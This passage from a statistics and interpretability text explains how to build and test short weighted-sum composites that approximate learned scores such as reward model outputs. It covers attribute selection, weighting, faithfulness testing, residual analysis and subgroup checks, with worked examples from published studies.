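Pairwise tests can also miss a relation completely. Suppose length and politeness are each either high (+1) or low (−1), independently and with equal probability, and a model gives a score of 1 when they match and 0 when they differ. Each attribute alone has no mutual information with the score. The sum of the two is −2 or 2 when they match and 0 when they differ, so it determines the score and has 1 bit of mutual information with it, even though the correlation between the sum and the score is zero.

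### Which objective to use

Maximising mutual information makes most sense when the score may rise and then fall with the composite, when there are thousands of cases, and when the analyst plans to show the link function with the weights. It also helps when the attributes are far from normal and the link is strongly curved, as in Sharpee and colleagues' photographs. If the link is known to rise throughout, rank correlation or a monotone curve is usually enough and needs less data. With a nearly straight link or only a few hundred cases, Pearson's correlation is safer.

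The composite's purpose also matters, because high mutual information does not guarantee the same decisions as the score, as Faucett and colleagues feared for their jet classifier. In an extreme example, a composite takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and the corresponding scores are 3, 1, 4 and 2. The mutual information is 2 bits, the highest possible, yet the composite and the score order only three of the six pairs the same way, which is no better than guessing. Someone who picked the case with the highest composite would get the second-lowest score.

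The remedy is to pass the composite through its link function and make decisions with the predicted score. This restores the right order in the example, but a reader can no longer assume that more of an attribute with a positive weight means a higher score, which was much of the appeal of a weighted sum.

An unrestricted link also allows a composite that just assigns a different number to each combination of attributes. For example, if ten yes/no attributes have the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, every combination of answers has its own total between 0 and 1,023. This composite keeps all the information the attributes contain about any score, so no other weights can give higher mutual information, but its weights don't indicate which attributes matter. Using few bins or requiring a smooth link makes such solutions much less likely.

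It is sensible to start with correlation and use mutual information as a check. The analyst can put the composite's correlation with the score, ρ, into −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) and compare the result with a direct estimate on held-out cases. For a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 0.07 bits. A direct estimate of 0.5 bits would mean that the composite predicts the score far better than a straight line suggests, and a plot of the score against the composite should show why. If the two values agree, the relation probably has little curvature that the correlation doesn't capture, though different weights might still reveal some.

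## Deciding how simple the composite should be

An analyst can use either correlation or mutual information to find the best weights for a list of attributes, but neither limits the length of the list. Adding an attribute can never lower the best correlation on the cases used for fitting, because the fit can give it a weight of zero. An analyst who looked only at faithfulness would therefore keep every candidate.

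A composite is simpler when a reader has to keep less in mind to use it. The analyst can simplify it by using fewer attributes or by choosing weights that are easier to remember.

### Shortening the list

Exhaustive search fits every possible set of a given size and keeps the best one. Lu and colleagues' 85 candidates form about 33 million sets of five, which a computer can fit because each fit only involves solving five equations. Faucett and colleagues' 7,545 candidates form about 2 × 10¹⁷ sets of five, which is too many to fit.

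Forward selection is much faster. It starts with the attribute that has the strongest correlation with the score, adds whichever attribute raises the composite's correlation most, and repeats. Choosing five attributes out of 85 takes 415 fits.

Forward selection adds one attribute at a time and never removes one it has already added. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by income minus spending, both standardised, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Income then has a correlation of only 0.22 with the score, and spending −0.22. Suppose savings have a correlation of 0.5 with the score and are otherwise unrelated to income and spending. Forward selection picks savings first and then adds income or spending, which gives a correlation of 0.53, whereas income and spending together would give 1. The third step adds the missing attribute, but savings stay on the list with a weight of zero.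 The analyst can avoid this by checking after each step whether removing or swapping an attribute would help.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) explains that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Modern programs can still find it for many long lists using branch and bound. They divide the possible sets into groups and calculate a limit on how well any set in a group could fit. If that limit is worse than the best set found so far, they discard the whole group without fitting its members. Bertsimas and colleagues showed in 2016 that a general-purpose solver could find provably best sets among hundreds to a few thousand candidates. A 2026 method by Meng and colleagues handles up to 100,000.

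The lasso chooses the attributes and the weights together. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

½ × average of (s − c)² + α × (|w₁| + … + |wₖ|)

If the attributes are uncorrelated and both they and the score are standardised, each weight without the penalty equals the attribute's correlation with the score. The penalty moves each weight towards zero by α, and any weight already within α of zero becomes zero. With α = 0.2, correlations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, would shrink all three by the same proportion and drop none.

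When the lasso is applied to the earlier composite of detail, accuracy and politeness, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, politeness drops out when α reaches 0.2. Detail and accuracy play identical roles, so the lasso gives them equal weights until both reach zero at α = 0.6, and no value of α produces a composite of one attribute. The penalty also distorts the weights. With α = 0.1 they are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.10, so politeness has less than a third of the weight of detail instead of half. A common remedy is to use the lasso only to choose the attributes and then refit their weights by least squares.

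The lasso is quick even with thousands of candidate attributes, but it does not guarantee the best set of a given size. Vidal and Ferry report that Bertsimas and colleagues' exact method gave more accurate and more interpretable models than the lasso.

### Rounded and equal weights

There is an exact formula for what an analyst loses by replacing the least-squares weights with simpler ones:

correlation of the simpler composite with the score = its correlation with the best composite × the best composite's correlation with the score

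The error of the least-squares composite is uncorrelated with each of its attributes. So if a rounded version has a correlation of 0.98 with the least-squares composite, its correlation with the score is 2% lower than that of the least-squares composite.

The weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 become 2, 2 and 1 without loss, because only their ratios matter. Most weights don't convert so neatly, and rounding each one separately may not give the best set of whole numbers. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that search for small whole-number weights directly. The resulting models, called scoring systems, are common in credit scoring and medicine. A method by Ustun and Rudin minimises the number of classification errors plus a penalty for each attribute used. For a composite, the analyst would replace the classification errors with the squared error.

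Whole-number weights on standardised attributes are still awkward to use by hand, because the reader has to standardise each value first. The alternative is to convert the weights to ordinary units, by dividing each one by its attribute's standard deviation, and then round them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) rounded each weight in a model of New York apartment prices to a number within a quarter of a standard error of the original weight. The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. Their simplest model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

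An even simpler option is to use equal weights, giving every standardised attribute +1 or −1. The classic defence of this is the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes calls a linear model proper if its weights predict the outcome as well as possible, and improper if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition or a decision to make them all equal. Earlier research had found that proper models beat clinicians' intuition at predicting numbers such as graduate students' grades. Collins, in *Model complexity*, reports that Dawes found equal weights did just as well as regression weights in many cases, and better than human judges.

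Dawes gives the example of predicting whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) recounts that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, and that later small studies had similar results. The example shows that a very crude sum can predict something important, but not how much better fitted weights would have done.

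Collins attributes much of the success of equal weights to the trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are usually somewhat wrong, but they are the same in every sample. Fitted weights partly reflect noise in the sample, and with few cases this can do more harm than the bias of equal weights. This argument is weaker for a learned score, because the model normally gives the same case the same score every time and can score as many cases as the analyst can collect. Fitted weights are therefore much less affected by noise. The main reason to use equal weights in a composite is that they are easy to remember.

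Equal weights are often nearly as accurate as the best weights. In the three-attribute example, they give a correlation of 0.70 with the score, compared with 0.72 for the best weights. They work especially well when the attributes are positively correlated with each other. Suppose the best weights for three attributes are 3, 2 and 1. An equal-weights composite has a correlation of 0.93 with the best composite if the attributes are uncorrelated, and 0.98 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

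Irrelevant attributes do much more damage. Adding ten attributes that are unrelated to everything else would cut the correlation of the equal-weights composite from 0.70 to 0.37. Least squares would give them weights close to zero. An analyst who wants equal weights therefore has to choose the attributes and their signs more carefully.

### Plotting faithfulness against the number of attributes

The usual way to choose the number of attributes is to find the best composite of each size and plot its faithfulness against size. The analyst should calculate faithfulness on held-out cases, because on the cases used for fitting, adding an attribute can never lower it.

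In the three-attribute example, the best composites of one, two and three attributes have correlations of 0.60, 0.69 and 0.72 with the score. They account for 36%, 48% and 52% of its variance, so the second attribute adds 12 percentage points and the third adds 4. An analyst would choose two attributes whether the rule is to stop where the curve flattens or to accept the shortest composite within 0.05 of the highest correlation.

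Real curves can be harder to read. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, simulated a two-dimensional liquid of 4,000 particles that was close to turning into a glass. They predicted how far each particle would move from the arrangement of its neighbours, which they described with 276 attributes. The outcome came from the simulation, so it was not a learned score, but the choice of length is the same. The lasso gave these correlations:

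| Number of attributes | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| All 276 (least squares) | 0.87 |

This curve flattens early and then gets steeper again. Going from one attribute to five adds 0.08, and going from five to ten adds 0.13. This is probably partly because the lists of three, four, five and seven attributes all include two attributes with a correlation of 0.99, so the second adds almost nothing. An analyst who stopped adding attributes at the first flat stretch would have stopped too soon. The lasso also may not have found the best set of each size, so the true curve could be higher for short lists.

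The models with the most attributes were accurate but hard to interpret. With all 276 attributes, least squares gave large weights of opposite sign to attributes that measure nearly the same thing. Ridge regression removed most of these opposing weights with little loss of accuracy, but it kept every attribute, so the model was still too long to explain briefly what makes a particle move.

A better list of candidates helped more than any selection method. Sharma and colleagues also tried 60 attributes that physicists had designed for such liquids, such as the local density and how well a particle's neighbours pack around it. They combined these into principal components and kept the two that correlated most strongly with the outcome. Those two reached a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.86 for the full list and only 0.55 for two components of the original 276 attributes. But a component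 is a weighted sum of every attribute on the list, so two components are not as simple as two named attributes. Sharma and colleagues could interpret one of the two as local packing, but the other mixed hexagonal order with other properties. The best single attribute, a measure of packing, had a correlation of 0.65.

Statisticians often choose the length of a model with the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion, which subtract a penalty for each attribute from a measure of fit. Sharma and colleagues found that neither gave any practical guidance. Both criteria guard against fitting noise, which is hardly a danger with as many cases as they had. With 20,000 cases, about the number they used for fitting, and a composite that accounts for half of the variance, the Bayesian criterion would accept any attribute that raises this share by more than about 0.025 percentage points. Learned scores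 have the same problem, because cases are usually plentiful. A statistical criterion can show that an attribute has a real effect, but not whether the effect is worth a reader's attention.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that no robust criterion exists yet and recommend using up to about five attributes. They also compared maps of the predicted and actual movement. At a correlation of about 0.7, the predicted map showed most of the fast and slow regions. At 0.55, it showed only some of them and got the large-scale pattern wrong. Such a comparison helps an analyst decide how faithful the composite needs to be, because it shows what a reader of the shorter composite would miss.

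### Putting a price on complexity

Mehdi and Tiwary (2024), in *Thermodynamics-inspired Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, turn the choice into a calculation. Their method, called TERP, gives each weighted sum a penalty for being unfaithful and another for being hard to interpret. The unfaithfulness is

U = 1 − |ρ|

where ρ is the correlation between the sum and the model's output. For the second penalty, they divide the absolute value of each weight by the total, so that the results add up to 1 like probabilities:

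pⱼ = |wⱼ| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

They then calculate the entropy of these shares, which they call interpretation entropy:

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n

Here n is the number of candidate attributes, and an attribute with no weight contributes nothing to the sum. S is 0 if one attribute has all the weight and 1 if all n have equal weights. Mehdi and Tiwary argue that the number of attributes alone is a poor measure of simplicity. They compare two equally accurate models with six attributes each. In one, two attributes have most of the weight, which makes it much easier to say what drives the prediction.

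The best composite is the one with the lowest total:

U + θS

The number θ determines how heavily the method penalises complexity. If θ is 0, the method considers only faithfulness and selects the longest composite. As θ rises, it selects shorter composites. The method's name comes from an analogy with physics, where a system at a fixed temperature settles into a balance between energy and entropy.

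The table applies this to the three-attribute example, with S divided by ln 3:

| Composite | U | S | Total at θ = 0.05 | Total at θ = 0.1 | Total at θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Detail and accuracy | 0.307 | 0.631 | 0.339 | 0.370 | 0.433 |
| All three, best weights | 0.279 | 0.960 | 0.327 | 0.375 | 0.471 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.300 | 1 | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0.500 |

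Two composites tie when θ equals the difference in U divided by the difference in S. The one- and two-attribute composites tie at (0.400 − 0.307) / 0.631, or about 0.147. The two- and three-attribute composites tie at (0.307 − 0.279) / (0.960 − 0.631), or about 0.086. The two-attribute composite is therefore best when θ is between 0.086 and 0.147.

The analyst still has to choose θ. Mehdi and Tiwary calculate the θ at which each composite ties with the next longer one, then pick the composite that is best over the widest range between two neighbouring ties. This favours a composite that remains the best choice across many values of θ. But the rule ignores the shortest composite, which is best for every θ above the highest tie, and the longest, which is best from zero up to the lowest tie. With three candidates, only the two-attribute composite lies between two ties, so the rule would choose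 it regardless of the data. In the example, it is best over a range of 0.061, while the three-attribute composite is best over a range of 0.086. The rule is more informative with a long list of candidates.

Values of θ also don't carry over from one study to another. If the list had seven more candidates, all with zero weight, S would be divided by ln 10 instead of ln 3, and both ties would occur at values of θ about 2.1 times as high.

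Interpretation entropy rates equal weights as the hardest to interpret, because no attribute stands out. In the table, the equal-weights composite is worse than the fitted one on both penalties, so it can never score better overall. That ranking makes sense for a reader who wants to know what matters most, but equal weights are the easiest to calculate by hand or remember. For a reader who has to do either, the number of attributes is a better measure of complexity than the entropy.

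TERP also has a narrower purpose, which is to explain one prediction at a time, whereas the example above summarises a whole sample. To explain why an image classifier had found eyeglasses in a photograph, Mehdi and Tiwary divided the photograph into 196 patches and made many copies in which random patches were replaced by their average colour. They fitted a weighted sum to the classifier's output on these copies, counting copies that resembled the original more heavily. The trade-off resulted in an explanation with three patches.

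The formula works for any weighted sum, so an analyst can use it for a composite that covers all cases, but one set of weights then has to fit every case. When Mehdi and Tiwary explained a model of a small molecule, they analysed 713 of the molecule's shapes separately and found that different angles were important in different regions. A single composite would have to average over those regions, so it would probably be less faithful at the same length.

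### Short formulas for molecules

Chemists often summarise the shape of a molecule by a learned number that tracks its progress from one stable shape to another. Zhang, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *Descriptors-free Collective Variables From Geometric Graph Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to produce such numbers directly from the positions of atoms. They then used the lasso to approximate each number with a weighted sum of named quantities. For alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that chemists often use as a test, they offered the lasso four angles along the molecule's backbone:

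c = 0.926φ + 0.06θ − 0.014ψ

The fourth angle dropped out. The result agrees with earlier work, which had identified φ as the main angle and θ as a subtler influence.

For table salt dissolving in water, the learned number tracks a sodium ion and a chloride ion as they separate. The approximation was

c = 0.86 × distance between the ions + 0.069 × bridging water molecules + 0.064 × oxygen atoms near the sodium + 0.007 × hydrogen atoms near the chloride

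In both formulas the absolute weights add up to 1, so they can be used directly in the entropy formula. If the entropy is not divided by ln n, raising e to its power gives an effective number of attributes. Three equal weights give 3, and the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.9. The formula for alanine dipeptide gives 1.3 and the one for salt gives 1.7, so both are close to one-attribute explanations, provided the quantities were on comparable scales. These figures describe only the weights, and a sum with one dominant attribute can still follow the learned number poorly.

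An attribute with a small weight can still matter a great deal in a few cases. Zhang, Bonati and colleagues measured how much the learned score for salt responds to each atom. While the ions were separating, the water molecules next to the sodium had much more influence than you would expect from their weights. Dropping the water terms would simplify the formula and hardly change its average fit, but it would leave out part of the mechanism.

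A 2026 study of a chemical reaction shows how misleading the average fit can be. The learned score is the committor, which *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (Mori, Okazaki and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability that a molecule, starting from a given arrangement of atoms with random velocities, reaches the end state of a reaction before the starting state. It is 0 at the starting state, 1 at the end state, and one half where the molecule is equally likely to reach either state first. Many chemists have fitted composites to the committor by passing a weighted sum of candidate variables through a fixed S-shaped curve and choosing the weights that make the simulated outcomes most likely.

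Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction*, studied retinal, the molecule that absorbs light in the eye, as it twists around one of its double bonds. They simulated 32,727 short paths and trained a neural network on the outcomes. The committor, a probability, jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 within a narrow region, so they worked with the raw value before a curve converts it into that probability. To find out which quantities the network relied on, they replaced each one with random values and measured how much the predictions worsened. Only four quantities mattered, all of them angles around the double bond.

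A program then searched for short formulas that predicted the outcomes well. The best formula with one angle was 6.22 cos θ₄. The best with two was −5.76 × (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂), an equal-weights composite. The formula with all four angles multiplies a sum of three cosines by a term that contains the fourth. As a composite, it would need six attributes, three of them products.

Töpfer and colleagues warn that the prediction error (the loss) is not a reliable sign of whether a formula has captured the mechanism. The four-angle formula reduced the error by only about 8% compared with the two-angle one, so anyone looking at a plot of error against length might well stop at two angles. But only the four-angle formula reproduces the S-shaped path seen in the simulations, where the molecule turns mostly through θ₁ at first, then through θ₂ near the midpoint, then through θ₁ again. The formulas with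 one and two angles imply a straight path on which both angles turn together.

An analyst can guard against this by writing down in advance which patterns in the learned score the composite has to reproduce, then checking for them at each length. For example, a reward model's score might drop sharply for unsafe answers. If unsafe answers are rare, an attribute for safety may add almost nothing to the correlation but still be one of the most important things to tell a reader.

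### Whether simplicity helps people

All these methods assume that a shorter or more lopsided sum is easier to use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model.

The first experiment randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used two or eight attributes, with its weights either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight attributes of each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so the groups with a model differed only in how it was presented. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

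People who saw the weights of the two-attribute model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw eight weights did worst, even compared with the groups that saw no weights. This supports keeping a composite short if people will read it.

When the model's predictions were good, people with the short, visible model followed them about as closely as people with a hidden eight-attribute model, measured by how far their estimates were from the predictions. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate on average than the people using it.

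The last two apartments were unusual. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models overpriced it because they added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not, although seeing the weights might be expected to help them spot the error. The number of attributes seemed to matter little for spotting such errors.

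A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. They were still no more likely to follow the short, visible model, but seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the large errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that estimating the price first had made them look at it properly.

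They tested this idea on another 800 people, all of whom used the two-attribute model. Half saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't. With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

These results only partly apply to composites. The participants were members of the public doing one task, and the weights they saw were the ones the model actually used. A composite only approximates the learned score, so a reader who calculates the composite correctly will still mispredict the score wherever the two differ. The two-attribute model was nearly as accurate as the eight-attribute one, so the experiments show that a short list is easier to use when little accuracy is lost, but not how much faithfulness is worth giving up for that ease.

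An analyst who publishes a composite can calculate both the composite and the learned score for every case, and flag the cases where they disagree most. Readers would then know when to look at the case itself instead of relying on the weights.

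## Testing how closely the composite follows the score

### Measuring faithfulness on new cases

A composite usually fits the cases used to build it better than it fits new ones, because the fitting also picks up chance patterns in those cases. The analyst should set some cases aside at the start and use them only for the final test. Ideally, these cases were also left out of the model's training data, since a model can memorise its training cases and score them differently from new ones. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, split each dataset into 50% for training the model, 30% for fitting a simple approximation of it, 10% for tuning the approximation and 10% for the final test.

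For a least-squares composite, R² equals the squared correlation on the fitting cases, but the two can differ on held-out cases. To calculate R² there, the analyst turns each composite value into a predicted score, using the line or link function from the fitting cases:

R² = 1 − average of (score − predicted score)² / variance of the score

If every prediction became too high by one standard deviation of the score, the correlation would stay the same but R² would fall by 1, for example from 0.52 to −0.48. Correlation is enough for someone who only wants to know which cases tend to score higher, but R² is better if they will read the composite as a prediction of the score.

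Either figure needs an interval. For a correlation r on n held-out cases, a common 95% interval is

tanh(artanh r ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

A correlation of 0.72 on 400 cases gives a range from 0.67 to 0.76, and on 20,000 cases it gives 0.71 to 0.73. The formula assumes the variables are roughly normal. If they are not, the analyst can use the bootstrap, which redraws the held-out cases many times with replacement and recalculates the result each time. *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) describes bootstrap intervals for R² and a test of whether two models differ in R². If the cases come in groups, such as several responses to one prompt, each group should stay together when the analyst splits the data and redraws cases.

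When cases are scarce, the analyst can use cross-validation. This involves dividing the cases into, say, ten parts, fitting the composite on nine, testing it on the tenth, and repeating until each part has been used for testing. The obvious way to calculate a confidence interval treats the errors as independent, even though each case also helps to fit the composites tested on the other parts. *Cross-validation* (2021) finds that such intervals are too narrow on average.

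The analyst also has to repeat the choice of attributes inside each split. Suppose there are 200 cases and 85 independent attributes, none of them related to the score. The five that fit best will still give a composite that has a correlation of about 0.35 with the score. An analyst who picks those five using all the cases, and refits only the weights in each split, will still see a correlation of about 0.3 in cross-validation, even though it would be zero on new cases.

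Another useful check is to compare the composite with others built from randomly chosen attributes. If random sets of five reach a correlation of 0.65 and the chosen five reach 0.70, a reader learns very little from the names on the list, because almost any five would have done nearly as well. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose a similar check for explanations of image models, and find that earlier measures of faithfulness fail it. They attribute some of the high faithfulness in earlier work to complicated functions, hidden from readers, that researchers used to map the explanation to the model's output. An analyst who publishes rounded weights should therefore test the rounded weights, and any analyst who needs a link function to get a good result should publish it too.

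### Comparing the composite with a flexible model

R² may be low because the list lacks an attribute that matters, or because the list is complete but its attributes combine into the score in some way other than a weighted sum. To find out which, the analyst can train a flexible model, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees), to predict the learned score from the same attributes.

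Suppose four reward models each have a composite of detail, accuracy and politeness, with these invented values of R² on held-out cases:

| Reward model | Composite | Flexible model | Composite's share of the flexible model's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.55 | 95% |
| B | 0.52 | 0.93 | 56% |
| C | 0.52 | 0.74 | 70% |
| D | 0.90 | 0.93 | 97% |

For model A, even a flexible combination of the three attributes leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, so attributes are probably missing. For model B, the three attributes contain nearly all the information needed, but a weighted sum can't express it, so the analyst should look for curved relationships and products of attributes rather than more attributes. Model C has both problems, and model D has little of either.

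The last column is a version of completeness, which *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) defines as the reduction in error that a theory achieves over a naive guess, divided by the largest reduction that any rule could achieve with the same attributes. The leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, while the best model tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

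With enough data, table lookup gives the best possible prediction by averaging the outcomes of all cases with identical attributes. This is practical for a handful of yes/no attributes. With continuous attributes, few cases match exactly, and a flexible model's accuracy is only a lower bound on what is achievable. Fudenberg and colleagues study human behaviour, which is noisy, so even the best possible rule makes errors. A trained model's scores usually contain no such noise, so if two cases have the same attributes but different scores, they must differ in something outside the list.

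Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, made this comparison for four real risk scores. COMPAS estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, Lending Club rates loans, and the Chicago Police score estimates the risk of being involved in a shooting. The fourth is a simple published formula for whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. For each score, they fitted a weighted sum, a sum in which each attribute has its own curve, a version that adds terms for pairs of attributes, and a random forest. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the units of each score:

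| Risk score and its range | Weighted sum | Sum of curves | Curves and pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club, 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago Police, 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Weapon formula, 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

COMPAS resembles model A, because every method falls short by about the same amount. Too little data could also cause this, so Tan and colleagues varied the number of cases. Adding 3,000 people lowered the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. They also tested for missing attributes in a second way. If an attribute that isn't on the list affects both the risk score and whether people reoffend, a model of the score and a model of the outcome should tend to make errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.10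 to 0.13 for COMPAS, compared with close to zero for the other three scores.

For Lending Club, the weighted sum is clearly worse than the rest, and giving each attribute a curve closes about 85% of the gap to the random forest. An analyst could probably get most of that improvement by transforming a few attributes. This would not work for the Chicago Police score, where curves hardly help and most of the gap remains even after adding terms for pairs of attributes. The weapon formula is itself a weighted sum, and the approximation recovered its weights of 3, 1 and 1, giving the other attributes zero.

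### Looking at the worst misses

If the composite is missing attributes, the residuals often help identify them. A residual is the learned score minus the score predicted from the composite. The analyst can read the 50 cases with the most positive residuals and the 50 with the most negative, and look for something the cases in each group share. Comparing them with well-predicted cases that have similar composite values also helps. For example, if 40 of the 50 most underpredicted responses contain a bulleted list, but lists are just as common in the well-predicted responses, that is little evidence that lists are a missing attribute.

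Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used residuals to improve a model of moral judgement. They used about 15 million decisions from an online experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare. Their simple model valued each group of pedestrians as a weighted sum of the people and animals in it, with penalties if the group was crossing illegally or if saving it meant swerving. They also trained a neural network on the same decisions.

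The largest residuals against the raw data were misleading. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. The simple model predicted the opposite and the network's prediction was similar, so the data were probably wrong. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked instead for dilemmas where the two models' predictions differed. These led them to add principles about how the two groups in a dilemma differed, for example in age or sex, which closed much of the gap in accuracy between the models.

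Explaining a learned score with a composite means comparing a simple model with a trained one, so large residuals usually reflect real failures of the composite. A few could come from errors in the attributes, such as a wrong word count, and the analyst should check for these first.

A language model can do some of the reading. In *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026), language models examine cases that a statistical model predicts badly and write formulas to correct it. In one example, the statistical model predicted too low a yield when two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, were both plentiful. A composite could include the product of the two amounts. The paper warns that fluent explanations are easy to produce, and selects formulas by how well they predict the residuals. An analyst should be equally strict with ideas from people, and test any new attribute on cases that weren't used to come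 up with it.

### Subgroups and shifted data

An approximation can match a model well on average but poorly for some groups. Balagopalan and colleagues approximated models for four tasks, including predicting which law students would pass the bar exam. They measured faithfulness as the share of cases where the approximation and the model made the same yes/no prediction. For a neural network trained on the law students, a sum of curves was 13.5 percentage points less faithful for the racial group it fit worst than on average. For a method that explains one prediction at a time, the gap was 21.4 points, even though its overall faithfulness was above 85% on every task. The group with the worst fit was not always the smallest. Balancing group sizes in the fitting data did not reliably reduce the gaps, and approximations with fewer attributes sometimes had larger ones.

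The average residual in each group matters especially to anyone who uses a composite to look for bias. If the learned score is on average 0.3 above the predicted score for men and 0.1 below it for women, the learned score favours men by 0.4 more than the composite does. Balagopalan and colleagues prove the equivalent result for yes/no predictions. Adding gender to the attributes would bring both average residuals to zero on the cases used for fitting, because least squares leaves no correlation between the residual and any attribute. But gender might then get a weight even if the model never receives it as an input.

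Faithfulness can also fall when the cases change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to close brackets in the right order. They then simplified the internal features that determine which earlier bracket the model attends to. When they reduced these features to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets, but it often differed on new patterns, where the original remained almost perfect. Another simplification did slightly better than the original when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, so a simplified model can make the original look either worse or better than it is. They also trained models on Java code and found that the simplified versions were less faithful on other programming languages.

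The same thing can happen to a composite. If length and detail go together in the cases used for fitting, the weights for the two may be wrong without harming the fit. The error appears when long responses with little detail become common. The analyst should therefore test the composite on the kinds of cases its readers will meet later, such as a new language or the following year's applicants. Refitting the weights on those cases can show whether only the average score has moved or the relationship between the attributes and the score has changed.

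### *Faithful to What?*

A composite that follows a model closely may still predict the true outcome poorly. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compares three models on each dataset: a neural network, a linear model trained directly on the true outcome, and a linear surrogate trained to copy the network. The surrogate is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so it is a composite with no limit on the number of attributes. Its R² with the network's output measures how faithfully it copies the network.

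The first test used an artificial outcome, x × sin(x) plus a little noise, with x between −4 and 4. The network predicted it with an R² of 0.98. The curve is symmetric around zero, so no sloping line fits it. Both linear models had an R² of about −0.01, and the surrogate's faithfulness was also −0.01.

The second dataset contains people's medical insurance costs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the true costs with an R² of 0.67. The linear model trained on the costs reached 0.78, and the network reached 0.87. Eshbaugh concludes that a linear model that explains a network faithfully differs from the one that best explains the data.

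The conclusion is right, but the 0.67 is hard to believe. On a large sample, the two linear models would differ only by the part of the network's error that is a linear function of the inputs. The gap between 0.78 and 0.67 would put that part at 11% of the variance in costs, out of a total network error of 13%. Adding a weighted sum of the inputs to the network's output would then raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, and ordinary training should already have made that improvement. The 0.67 seems more likely to come from a small test sample or a mistake in the calculation. If a network has no such linear errors left, the surrogate should predict the true values about as well as a linear model trained on those values.

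The other figures support the distinction even without the 0.67. No weighted sum of the inputs can predict costs better than the best linear model, so the network's advantage (0.87 against 0.78) must come from the 8% of its variance that the surrogate misses. The surrogate therefore explains most of the variation in the network's predictions, but not why the network beats a linear model.

The third dataset covers house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of incomes and then also tested them on the lowest and highest 10%. The errors here are typical errors in predicting the actual price:

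| Incomes | Surrogate's faithfulness (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The high-income results are the paper's best evidence. The surrogate was as faithful to the network there as in the middle range, but it was more accurate than the network at high incomes and much less accurate in the middle range. The network had become unreliable on unfamiliar cases, which could not be detected by measuring the surrogate's faithfulness. Checking whether the learned score is right requires comparing it with the true outcomes.

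Eshbaugh attributes the low faithfulness among low-income cases to the network behaving in a strongly nonlinear way. A simpler explanation may be that the network's predictions vary less within this group, since R² compares the error with the variance in the group being tested. If the predictions had half as much variance there, the same average error would lower R² from 0.65 to 0.30. Analysts who compare subgroups should therefore report the typical error in the units of the score as well as R².

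### One composite or several

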